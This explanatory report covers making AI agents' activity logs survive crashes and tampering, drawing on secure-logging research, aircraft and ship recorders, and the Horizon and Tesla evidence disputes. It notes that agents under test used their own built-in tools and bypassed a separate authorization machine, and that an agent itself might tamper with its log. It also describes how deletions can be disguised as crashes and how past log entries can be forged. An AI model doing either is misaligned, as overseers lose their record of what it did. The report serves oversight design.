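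After *f* crashes, the remaining *f* + 1 machines are enough to save new records. They can also recover every earlier record, because at least one of them has a copy. Each record was saved on at least *f* + 1 machines, and two groups of that size with no machine in common would need 2*f* + 2 machines, one more than the system has.

With only 2*f* machines, the system would have to continue with half of them after *f* crashes. This is unsafe because a network fault that separated the two halves could let each continue without the other, producing two different logs. The rule also assumes that machines stop when they fail. Handling machines that send false data requires stronger methods.

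Replication can be fast enough for an agent. *Using Paxos to Build a Scalable, Consistent, and Highly Available Datastore* (2011) tested a replicated database that stored its log on flash drives and found that most writes took 6 milliseconds or less. Machines on different continents would take longer to confirm a record.

Calculations that assume machines fail independently are misleading if the machines share a weakness. Suppose each of three machines is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would be down together about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose all three belong to one cloud account, which is locked 0.1% of the time because of billing errors or security checks. All three machines would be unavailable during a lock, so locks would cause more than three times as much downtime as those overlapping failures. Adding two more machines to the same account would not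 reduce the downtime from locks.

Shared credentials are a greater danger to records that the log has already saved. If one password allows deletion on all three machines, a faulty cleanup script that uses it can erase every copy in seconds. Replication may also copy the deletion from one machine to the others. At least one copy should therefore be in an account with different administrators and credentials, and the account that sends records should not be able to delete them.

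A shared software fault can also stop every machine at once. *Multimmit* gives a coordinated upgrade as an example, and notes that copies held only in memory would be lost. Each machine therefore has to write its copy to disk.

### Containers, full disks and overwritten buffers

Many agents run in containers that exist for only a few minutes. Files inside a container usually disappear with it, so a record may be lost even after a successful flush. The container resets of July 2026 wiped recent parts of transcripts in a similar way. The harness should write to storage outside the container, and the system that shuts the container down should first wait for confirmation that the last records have arrived.

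A more ordinary problem is a full disk, which the agent can cause by downloading large files, so the log should have its own reserved space. The error may also reach the recorder late. The Linux manual page lists lack of space among the errors a flush can return, and on some network storage the earlier write may have seemed to succeed. A recorder that never flushes, or ignores the result, could go on losing records for hours.

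A fixed-size buffer can lose records even when the disk works. A recorder might keep 10,000 records in memory while it waits for the network. At 50 records a second, the buffer fills in 200 seconds. After that, the recorder has to overwrite old records, drop new ones or make the agent wait. Storing the backlog on disk gives it more time, but an hour without a connection still produces 180,000 records.

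### Should an agent stop when its recorder fails?

Under write-ahead logging, the harness does not take a covered action if it cannot first record the intended action. This is sensible for the agent that pays invoices, because a payment can normally wait an hour, while an unrecorded payment could lead to a dispute that nobody can settle. Stopping payments also gives the firm an incentive to repair the recorder quickly.

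Stopping when its log fails is harder to justify for an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine store, because the vaccines may spoil before anyone arrives. An unrecorded change of temperature would do less harm, and a separate thermometer could supply part of the missing history. The agent should probably continue with a small set of permitted actions, save what records it can in a backup recorder, and call a person at once.

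An agent may also be halfway through a job. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that a failure can leave a database half-migrated. Stopping the agent at that moment could make the database unusable, so the operator might let the agent finish or reverse the current step first.

These examples suggest deciding in advance whether an agent may keep using each tool when logging fails, based on whether delay or a missing record would do more harm. An agent could keep reading files during a short failure, for instance, but not send money. An attacker could exploit either rule by deliberately causing a crash, which could halt an agent that must stop or hide the actions of one that may continue.

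### How to find the gaps

An operator can apply such a rule only if it knows that the recorder has failed. Sequence numbers reveal records missing from the middle of a log. If record 4,100 is followed by 4,111, ten are missing. The harness has to assign the numbers before the records enter any buffer, because if the storage machine numbers them on arrival, the records that got through will have consecutive numbers and hide the gap.

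A restart can also hide a loss. Suppose the harness had issued numbers up to 4,110, but the disk had saved records only up to 4,100 when the power failed. If the harness resumes at 4,101, it will reuse ten numbers for different events. Adding a new run number after each restart distinguishes record 4,101 of run 8 from record 4,101 of run 7.

Like a hash chain, sequence numbers cannot show that the newest records are missing. To help with this, the recorder can send heartbeats, short messages with the latest sequence number, at fixed times. It sends them even when the agent is idle, which helps another machine distinguish an idle agent from a broken recorder. If heartbeats are due every ten seconds and none arrives for thirty, that machine can raise an alarm.

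Heartbeats also help to measure how many records were lost. If the last heartbeat before the power cut gave the number 4,110 and the recovered log ends at 4,100, at least ten records are missing. There may be more, because the agent could have kept working after that heartbeat. At 50 records a second, ten seconds without a heartbeat could mean another 500 missing records.

The heartbeat should travel through the same buffers and connections as the records, because a heartbeat sent by a separate program may keep arriving after the recorder has frozen.

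## What protects the log if an attacker controls the machine?

If a recovered log is missing its last ten records, a power cut may have lost them, or an intruder may have deleted them and then crashed the machine. A hash chain gives the same result in both cases. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts saw evidence of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated.

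Once an attacker has full control of a machine, a defence can protect only the records made before the takeover. It can make the removal of those records detectable, or store them somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

### Telling a crash from a deletion

Evolving keys stop an intruder from forging earlier records, but they do not fully protect the log. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that an intruder can remove records and crash the machine, leaving the log in a state that looks just like the result of a power failure.

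The logging system SLiC encrypts each record and writes it to a position in the file that looks random. The verifier has the starting keys, so it can recompute the positions and put the records back in order. An intruder cannot tell which encrypted entry describes the break-in, so they can only delete entries blindly. This leaves holes throughout the log, which the verifier can distinguish from a real crash because a crash loses the newest records.

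*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) gives the verifier a rule for deciding how much loss is normal. If the machine's caches can hold *c* records and the highest record number in the recovered log is *n*, the verifier treats records *n* − *c* + 1 to *n* + *c* as unreliable. With *c* = 100 and *n* = 10,000, records 9,901 to 10,000 may be missing without any tampering, and up to 100 later ones may never have reached the disk. An intruder who deletes five of the 10,000 records at random escapes notice only if all five are among the last 100, which has a chance of about one in 11 billion.

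With SLiC, the verifier may have to decrypt and reorder the whole file to search for one payment, which Avizheh and colleagues call impractical. SLiC's protection also depends on the intruder seeing the file only once. An insider who had seen earlier versions could restore one and claim that a crash had destroyed the later entries. Avizheh and colleagues argue that no scheme can rule this out if the verifier has only its starting keys and can trust no key left on the machine.

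They therefore add a small protected memory, which the intruder can read only after the takeover. It holds a fast key, which changes with every record, and a slow key, which changes at random (for example, once every 100 records on average). A crash can easily destroy the fast key, but it seldom happens while the slow key is changing, so a missing slow key is suspicious. If the slow key is still there, it proves that the log had reached at least the record where that key came into use, and the intruder does not know which record that was.

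This works better against large deletions than small ones. If the intruder deletes 500 more records than a normal crash could explain, the chance that the slow key did not change at any of those extra records is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. For 50 records it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Avizheh and colleagues suggest adding more keys that change at different rates. Their scheme keeps the records readable and in order, and in their tests on a desktop computer and a Raspberry Pi it was considerably faster than SLiC. A later paper, *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019), proposes a way of encoding the log that combines recovery after a crash with protection for earlier records.

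All of this is designed for machines that rarely contact the verifier. An agent with a constant connection can rely on frequent checkpoints instead, each sent after a flush. If the recovered log is shorter than the latest checkpoint shows, either the storage failed or somebody deleted records. Only the records after that checkpoint remain ambiguous, which is about 50 records if the agent writes 50 a second and sends a checkpoint every second.

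*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) addresses the related problem of getting a security alert out of a machine that an intruder is taking over. It protects alerts from tampering while they wait in a buffer on the compromised machine, even if the intruder also controls the network. It can also hide whether the machine has raised an alert, so that intruders don't know there is one to stop. The software still has to create the alert before the intruder gains control, and an intruder can always disconnect the machine, though missing heartbeats would reveal that. Bowers and colleagues report minimal overhead, based on data from a large company and measurements of individual machines.

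### The moments before a record is safe

When an intruder attacks the machine, the loss window lasts from an event until its record is out of the intruder's reach. Suppose a doctored invoice exploits a flaw in the program that the agent uses to open it. The operating system logs the program's activity, but it keeps the records in memory and sends them to another machine every 30 seconds. If the intruder gains full control before the next batch is sent, the records of the break-in may never reach the protected log.

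According to Ahmad and colleagues, ordinary systems often hold records for tens of seconds, while an intruder may need only a few hundred milliseconds to remove them. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that every earlier proposal for secure logging had overlooked this gap by assuming that each record was protected at the moment the event happened.

Their remedy, KennyLoggings, computes an integrity tag inside the core of the operating system as the event happens, before the record enters a queue. An intruder can still delete the record, but a reader can detect the interference. KennyLoggings slowed programs that generate many log records by 8% to 11%. A later system, QuickLog2, speeds up checking by merging all the tags into one value. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) consider this a weakness, because a reader may learn that something changed without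 learning which record it was. That matters after a break-in, when an investigator wants to keep using the untouched records. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists this as a requirement for any secure log.

Flaws in software can also undermine a sound method. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023) examined journald, the logging system in many versions of Linux, which seals old records with keys that change over time. One flaw let an attacker forge past entries in a way the checking tool did not detect.

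HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, tries to save the records themselves by sending them over a USB cable to a small separate computer. That computer accepts new records but changes or deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from a remote administrator. The prototype cost $120.

Sending each record immediately would slow the machine too much. A modern computer can produce hundreds of thousands of log records a second, but the USB connection handled only about 12,000 small writes a second. HardLog therefore treats 11 types of request to the operating system as critical, mainly those that start programs or change permissions. The machine does not carry out a critical request until the device has received the request's record and everything still in the buffer. The other 33 types, such as opening a file, go ahead at once, and their records follow shortly afterwards.

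The longest delay for these other records is:

delay = 2*t* + *c*

Here *t* is the time to send a full buffer, and *c* is a small constant for getting access to the processor and the connection. The factor of two accounts for a record that arrives just after sending has started for the previous batch. With a 1 MB buffer, *t* was about 6 milliseconds.

| System | Protection | Longest delay before protection | Slowdown |
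|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | Reveals tampering | None | 8–11% for programs that log heavily |
| HardLog, 1 MB buffer | Keeps the record | Under 15 ms; none for critical events | 6.3% on average for a range of programs |
| HardLog, 10 MB buffer | Keeps the record | 83 ms; none for critical events | Less than with 1 MB, but not measured in the same way |

Ahmad and colleagues measured HardLog's delays while a hostile program flooded the log, repeating the test 1,000 times for each buffer size. The slowdown varied widely around the average. For some very short file operations, HardLog added as much as 6.9 times the original running time, though Linux's standard audit system added as much as 14.8 times.

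HardLog also avoids the false alarms that tamper-evident systems often raise after ordinary crashes, which can destroy tags still in memory. An administrator can read the saved records instead of guessing why a tag is missing. However, the administrator reaches the HardLog device through the machine it monitors, so an intruder can block access to the records until somebody recovers the machine.

An AI agent's own log is much smaller than an operating system's. At 50 records a second and about 90 microseconds for each small write, a harness could send every record to such a device immediately and spend less than 0.5% of its time on this. HardLog's distinction between critical and routine events is useful for the operating system's records, but the harness probably doesn't need it.

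### After the record leaves the machine

A copy of the log stored elsewhere is safe only if the intruder cannot reach it. An intruder who fully controls the agent's machine has every password and key on it, including the credential that the harness uses to send records.

The simplest precaution is to let that credential add records but not read, change or delete them. On some storage services, permission to add a file also allows replacing an existing file of the same name, so the storage has to keep every version or refuse duplicate names. The intruder can still send large amounts of junk. HardLog's device refuses new records when it is nearly full, so junk cannot push out the old ones. If the monitored machine has not yet been taken over, it also pauses any program whose actions need logging until the administrator has made space.

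A one-way link gives stronger protection because no data can travel back to the agent's machine. In a typical design, an optical cable has a light source at the agent's end and only a sensor at the other. The intruder cannot use this cable to log in to the storage machine or read its records, though a malformed record might still exploit a flaw in the software that receives it. The harness also gets no confirmation that a record has arrived, so it cannot use the link to make sure a payment's record is safe before sending the payment. To make up for this, the harness can send each record several times, and the receiver can use sequence numbers to find gaps.

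Write-once storage protects records even from some people with administrator rights. Physical write-once drives are slow, however, and someone has to replace them when they are full. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, a write-once USB drive took 128 milliseconds to store 1 MB of records and a write-once memory card took 24 milliseconds, compared with about 6 for HardLog's device. The administrator also has to read such a drive through the monitored machine, which may return false data after a break-in.

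Cloud storage can apply a similar rule in software through a retention lock, which blocks changes and deletion until a set date. A privileged account can remove some locks early. Those locks offer little protection from an intruder who has stolen that account's password, so a log meant as evidence needs one that no customer account can remove or shorten. Even then, the operator should find out what happens to the data if somebody closes the account or stops paying for it.

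A strict lock also preserves mistakes. If the harness accidentally records a customer's password, the operator cannot remove it until the lock expires. One solution is to encrypt sensitive text and destroy the key when the text must be erased. But anyone who can destroy the key can make a locked record unreadable, so the key needs as much protection as the record.

The remaining precaution is to separate the people and accounts that run the agent from those that run the log. *aiAuthZ* does this by keeping its rules, audit log and stored passwords on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. An intruder who takes over that machine defeats the design. The separation also fails if the agent can act without going through that machine. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those tools and never contacted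 the separate machine, so the operator must disable the built-in tools.

### What trusted hardware adds

Some processors can run a small program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it so that even the operating system cannot read its memory. Many computers also have a security chip that can store keys and keep a counter that only goes up. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses a trusted execution environment to detect tampering in operating-system logs.

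The hardware's main benefit is that full control of the operating system alone doesn't let an intruder copy the signing key and use it elsewhere. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program it is running, so a remote verifier can check that it is the expected logging program.

A counter on the chip can help distinguish a crash from a deletion when the machine has no network connection, because an intruder who deletes records cannot turn the counter back. The harness saves each record to disk before the chip raises the counter by one, so a crash between the two steps leaves the log one record ahead of the counter. If the log is behind the counter, it has lost records that were already on disk, and a power cut is an unlikely explanation.

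Trusted hardware cannot check whether a record is true, so it will sign false records from intruders who control the machine. It also does not stop them from deleting records on an ordinary disk. HardLog's device can prevent deletion because it has its own storage.

Readers also have to trust several parties and assumptions that they usually cannot check for themselves:

- The manufacturer has kept no copy of the keys, and its design has no flaw that leaks them.
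- The logging program inside the hardware works as intended.
- Nobody has tampered with the hardware physically. Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, as other designers of such systems do.
- Whoever set up the hardware was honest.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that their device is hard to break into because it has only one connection to the outside. The prototype ran Linux, a large system with many possible flaws, so they suggest using a smaller or mathematically verified system in a finished product.

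The last assumption matters most to the timber supplier, because HardLog's administrator creates the device's keys and can order it to delete records. If that administrator works for the firm that paid the wrong account, the firm can delete records the supplier might need, even though the device protects the firm from intruders. To prevent this, the firm could have its auditor set up the device and keep the only credentials that allow deletion.

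### Which defences still hold

The table covers records that reached the defence before the attack. "Keeps" means the record survives, and "reveals" means a reader can detect a change but may not be able to recover the original.

The agent has only its ordinary tools. If it gains full control of the machine, the intruder's column applies. The cloud administrator has full rights over the account that contains both the agent's machine and the log storage. The operator controls that account, the logging software and the starting keys. It can also choose not to record an event, and no defence in the table would reveal the omission.

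| Defence | Agent | Intruder with full control | Cloud administrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file that only another local account can change | Keeps | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Evolving keys | Reveals | Reveals, unless the loss looks like a crash | Reveals, unless a saved copy of the machine contains old keys | Fails |
| Separate append-only device | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, but rarely available on rented machines | Fails, unless an outsider controls deletion |
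| Remote storage with an add-only credential | Keeps | Keeps | Fails | Fails |
| Retention lock that no customer account can shorten | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps until the lock expires, if the account stays open | Keeps until the lock expires, if the account stays open |
| Checkpoints held by independent witnesses | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| Full copy held by an independent party | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

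## What have aircraft and ship recorders shown about surviving a crash?

An agent's records are safest once a copy has reached storage that the failing machine cannot affect. For decades aircraft had no practical way to send such a copy during flight, so engineers built a container that could survive the loss of the aircraft. The container usually protects the recording. Investigators have more often lacked a recording because the recorder overwrote it or stopped too early, or because nobody could find the wreck.

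### How the memory survives

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and altitude several times a second, and a cockpit voice recorder, which saves cockpit sounds. Some aircraft combine the two in one unit. Both record in a loop, so new data replace the oldest.

The armour protects mainly the memory chips, which sit inside insulation and a steel or titanium case. Investigators can remove the memory and read it with laboratory equipment even if the crash has destroyed the electronics around it. The recorder is usually in the tail, where it is more likely to survive. Its beacon sends out sound pulses underwater for up to 30 days, at depths of up to 6,000 metres.

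EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, sets the main tests. Its current standard is ED-112B, published as *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023). Manufacturers' documents give the limits for impact and fire. The impact figure below comes from the *Component Maintenance Manual* (2016) for a widely used voice recorder, the FA2100, and the fire figures come from Curtiss-Wright's *How do Flight Recorders Survive Aircraft Accidents?*

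| Danger | Test |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 times the acceleration of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Burning jet fuel | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes |
| Burning seats and luggage | 260 °C for 10 hours |

If the force in the impact test rises and falls smoothly, like half a sine wave, the change in speed is:

2/π × 3,400 × 9.81 m/s² × 0.0065 s ≈ 138 m/s

This is like stopping from about 500 km/h in less than half a metre.

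The standard also requires tests for deep-sea pressure and immersion in seawater. EUROCAE's *ED-112B Change1* (2025) proposes changes to both tests. The memory in Air France 447's recorders was still readable after nearly two years about 3,900 metres down. The recorder of the cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank in a hurricane in 2015 with all 33 crew, lay at 4,650 metres and yielded more than 26 hours of data and sound from the bridge.

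### Fixed and floating capsules on ships

A ship's voyage data recorder saves position, speed, radar picture and radio calls, along with conversations on the bridge. Ships can carry a protected copy of this data in a capsule fixed to the ship, one that floats free, or both. Performance standards that apply from 2014 require the protected copy to cover at least 48 hours, up from 12, and the recorder to also keep at least 30 days of data inside the ship.

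| | Fixed capsule | Float-free capsule | Storage inside the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the ship sinks | Goes down with the ship | Floats to the surface | Goes down without special protection |
| How searchers find it | An underwater beacon | A radio beacon | They have to reach the ship |
| Main weakness | Recovery from deep water | It may get trapped or drift away | Fire and water |
| Best suited to | Fire, or sinking in shallow water | Sinking in deep water | An incident that somebody reports weeks later |

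Investigators don't have to search the seabed for a float-free capsule, but it has to release at the right moment. A fixed capsule avoids that risk because it has no release mechanism. The storage inside the ship would be of little use after a sinking, but investigators can use it to study a minor collision long after the capsules have overwritten their recordings.

### Four accidents, four different problems

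On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening broke away from an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and the voice recorder was undamaged. But the recorder kept only about the last two hours of sound, and it went on recording at the airport until it had overwritten the audio of the accident. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about 80 minutes after the panel came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

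Under the airline's manual, the pilots should have pulled the recorder's circuit breaker after the accident to cut its power and preserve the recording. They did not, and the audio from the flight was gone by the time maintenance staff arrived. The flight data survived on two recorders. The protected one held about 68 hours, and the other, which airlines use for routine monitoring and no rule requires to be crash-proof, held almost 32. The NTSB could not determine from these data whether anything besides the noise had repeatedly kept the captain and a flight attendant from reaching each other over the aircraft's internal phone.

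The same report lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. An aircraft that narrowly avoids a collision is often undamaged and can keep flying while its recorder overwrites the earlier audio. Both aircraft in a 2023 near-collision at Austin, Texas, kept flying and lost their audio this way.

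On Jeju Air flight 2216, by contrast, the recorders stopped too soon. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan, South Korea, without its landing gear down and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. According to Good Morning America's account of the investigators' preliminary report, the control tower warned of birds at 08:57:50, both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, and the aircraft hit the structure at 09:02:57. The missing four minutes and seven seconds include the entire final emergency landing.

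According to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*, a prominent theory is that the recorders stopped because the aircraft lost all electrical power. Officials said they could still find the cause of the accident from other data. However, Associated Press' *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reported in August that officials had still not announced a formal cause. In 2025, investigators planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, but they cancelled the announcement after bereaved families and other pilots accused them of blaming the dead crew. The missing four minutes of sound and flight data might have helped to settle that dispute.

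Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and searchers did not recover its recorders until May 2011, long after the beacons had stopped. Before the recovery, investigators relied largely on wreckage from the surface and on fault messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite. The messages pointed to a problem with the airspeed readings, but they did not include what the pilots said or how they moved the controls.

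Nobody has found the recorders of Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Satellite data suggest the plane turned off its route and flew south over the Indian Ocean, and debris later washed ashore on islands and the coast of East Africa. According to the Associated Press's *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026), the search company has until 30 June 2027 to cover the remaining 7,429 square kilometres of its current search area. The company will receive $70 million only if it finds the wreckage.

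Finding the voice recorder may not explain why the aircraft turned. The flight continued for hours afterwards, so a recorder that kept only the last two hours of sound and ran until the end would have overwritten the conversation at the turn. The flight data recorder, which keeps a longer record, would probably be more useful.

### What each remedy fixes

Engineers and regulators have responded with four main remedies, none of which solves all four problems.

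| Remedy | Overwritten audio (Alaska 1282) | Recording stops early (Jeju 2216) | Slow recovery (Air France 447) | Recorders never found (Malaysia 370) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-hour recording | Yes, if somebody secures it in time | No | No | No, but it would preserve more if found |
| Backup power | No | Yes, while the battery lasts | No | No |
| Deployable recorder | No | No | Probably | Possibly |
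| Sending data during flight | Yes, if it includes audio | Only until the transmitter loses power | Yes, for the data sent | Yes, unless transmission stops |

US law is phasing in a requirement for 25-hour voice recorders. The 25 hours count only while the recorder has power, so if an aircraft is powered for 12 hours a day, the crew and airline have about two days to secure a recording. That should be enough when everyone knows about the event, but it may be too short when the event is reported late. The NTSB's list includes three runway incursions with delayed notification. The NTSB therefore also wants airlines to give ground staff a clear duty to preserve recordings, and it made a similar request in 2002.

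A design rule from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires recorders with less than 25 hours of capacity to stop automatically within 10 minutes of a crash impact. Such a stop would not have saved the Alaska audio, because the aircraft landed normally and an impact detector would not have been triggered.

Backup power protects recorders against an electrical failure, which may be what happened at Muan. The same EASA rule requires a voice recorder to use the most reliable electrical supply available, as long as this does not endanger essential systems. A separate battery can take over if the aircraft's supply fails, and one that lasted ten minutes would have kept the recorder running through the four missing minutes. A battery that powers only the voice recorder and its microphone would save cockpit sound but not flight data, because the flight data recorder also needs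 working sensors and the electronics that collect their readings.

A deployable recorder is the aircraft version of a ship's float-free capsule. It sits near the aircraft's outer surface and separates when sensors detect a crash or immersion in water. It then floats and sends a radio signal. This could shorten a search like the one for Air France 447 from years to days. However, the mechanism may fail to release the recorder, or may release it when there has been no crash. A floating recorder can also drift, so its position may not show where the wreckage lies.

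If an aircraft transmits recorder data during flight, investigators can read at least some of it without finding the recorder. EUROCAE's *ED-112A* (2013) covered recorders on board. The 2023 edition adds systems for transmitting recorder data and gives aircraft lost in deep water or mountains as a reason to use them. An aircraft could transmit all the time or start when it detects trouble. The second method needs less transmission capacity but may miss the cause unless the system also sends data stored from before the trouble began.

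Transmission can fail along with the aircraft. A loss of power can shut off the transmitter, and a steep turn can point its antenna away from the satellite. The EUROCAE standard does not define the ground system that receives the data, so it does not specify who holds the copy there.

A simpler remedy is to send only the aircraft's position. EASA guidance describes automatic ways to find where a flight ended, including after accidents that nobody could have survived. The guidance explicitly excludes unlawful interference, such as a hijacker disabling the equipment. A similar exclusion would be a serious weakness in an agent's log, which may have to survive tampering by an intruder or by the agent itself.

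### What carries over to an agent's log

The first lesson is that a recorder needs power and control that do not depend on the thing it records. For an agent, this is a further reason to run the recorder as a separate service, with its own computing resources and credentials. As with the cockpit battery, keeping the recorder running is not enough, because the harness must also keep sending it records.

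Pulling the circuit breaker on an aircraft's voice recorder after landing preserves the recording, but somebody could also pull it during flight to stop the recording. Software can separate preserving records from stopping recording. An operator who learns of a disputed payment can order the log service to keep every existing record while it continues to add new ones. The people who run the agent may need permission to give that order, but they should not be able to cancel it or turn off recording.

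Logs also have to be kept long enough for people to notice a problem and secure them. After a wrong payment, as after a runway incursion, nothing may be broken and the system keeps running. An operator should therefore set retention in days rather than by file size. Balakrishnan and colleagues' programming agent generated about 80 KB of log data in 30 seconds. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would produce 230 MB a day, and a 10 GB loop would hold about 43 days of data. If ten such agents shared the loop, it would hold about four days, too little if a supplier complains after a week. A malfunctioning agent that repeats the same action at high speed could overwrite the record of how its fault began even sooner.

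Aircraft and ships also show the value of keeping copies with different weaknesses. Alaska's monitoring recorder did not have to be armoured, but it held a second copy of the flight data. The cockpit audio had only one copy, and a missed procedure was enough to lose it. A ship's internal storage covers weeks that its capsules do not. An operator of AI agents could similarly keep a searchable copy for daily work and a locked copy under another organisation's control.

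Armour matters less for AI agents than for aircraft and ships, because a connected agent can send its records elsewhere before its machine fails. A fireproof case around the agent's own disk would then add little. Software also has no equivalent of the 3,400 g test, because an attacker, unlike a fire, can study a defence and change tactics.

An agent that steers a ship or drone out of network range is closer to the aircraft case. It may need a protected recorder on board with enough storage for the longest time it is expected to be offline, and it should send the stored records as soon as it reconnects.

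## What has happened when an interested party held the records?

A recording that survives a crash can still be of little use to one side of a dispute if the other side controls it. Custody consists of five powers over records: writing, storing, reading, deleting and interpreting them. To interpret a record, a reader needs access to it, software that can open it and knowledge of what each entry means. Different parties can hold different powers over the same record.

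In each of two court cases, one about a British accounting system and one about an American car crash, a company with a stake in the outcome held most of these powers. Securities regulators and air-accident investigators work under rules meant to prevent that.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, entered their sales, payments and cash counts into it. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

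Horizon logged the product, amount, time, counter and user name for each transaction. Fujitsu collected these logs in an archive, sealed the files with checksums, and looked for gaps in the record numbers when it retrieved them. The Post Office could order extracts, though its contract covered only a limited number each year. Subpostmasters could not order extracts, but they could print reports in the branch for recent weeks only.

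In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a High Court claim by 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the reliability of the Horizon system. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He held that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version that replaced it in 2010 was only slightly better at first. He rated the version in use by the time of the trial much more highly. The barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, draw the lesson that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful witness evidence.

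The Post Office had insisted for years that nobody could change a branch's records remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so. Fujitsu's witnesses first said that an inserted transaction would carry a distinctive counter number. They later conceded that Fujitsu staff could also insert one through the branch's own counter, where it would look like the subpostmaster's work. The High Court found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster knowing. Until 2015, Fujitsu's log of its most privileged users recorded when they signed in and out but not what they changed.

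At trial, the Post Office argued that Horizon was reliable and that remote changes were rare and controlled. Fujitsu was not a party, but its employees gave evidence for the Post Office. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. In 2024 Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, apologised and told members of Parliament that the system had contained bugs and that Fujitsu had helped with the prosecutions. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute the same year.

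A dispute at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, shows why access to a log may not be enough to establish what happened. In 2012 the Post Office's Horizon system reversed a customer's bill payment there after a connection fault. The extract the Post Office normally used made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, which he denied. A Fujitsu engineer with fuller data could see that the system had done it automatically. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, then warned in an internal report that the basic extracts might mislead courts if nobody knew which other data to request.

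Fujitsu's powers to write and interpret the records did the most harm. It could write entries under another person's name, and it had the knowledge needed to read the records correctly. It also kept a separate log of known errors, in which engineers described faults as they found them. The Post Office resisted disclosing this log early in the litigation, and it became some of the subpostmasters' best evidence. The sealed archive could not have served the same purpose, because a bug that recorded a payment twice left two well-formed entries with valid checksums.

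### Tesla's crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on. He dropped his phone, looked down for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car's Autopilot computer packed its data on the crash into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can use this file to make an augmented video, which is camera footage marked with what the system detected and planned. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers at once, and that the servers automatically confirmed its arrival. Electrek (2025), a news site whose account is hostile to Tesla, says the car uploaded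 it within about three minutes of the crash. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard in Teslas. The data stayed on the computer's chip because marking a file this way does not erase it immediately.

The Florida Highway Patrol had that computer but could not read the file. About two months after the crash, its investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the appointment. A technician copied data from the media unit and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the plaintiffs (Angulo and the dead woman's family) explained that switching on the computer could start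 updates and overwrite the snapshot.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but told them it had never received the full snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that its staff had searched for the file by the computer's identification number and by a trip identifier. Both searches failed, so Tesla concluded that the car had not sent it.

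In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this was what he would do to destroy evidence. The two sides agreed on a safer method, and in October he searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

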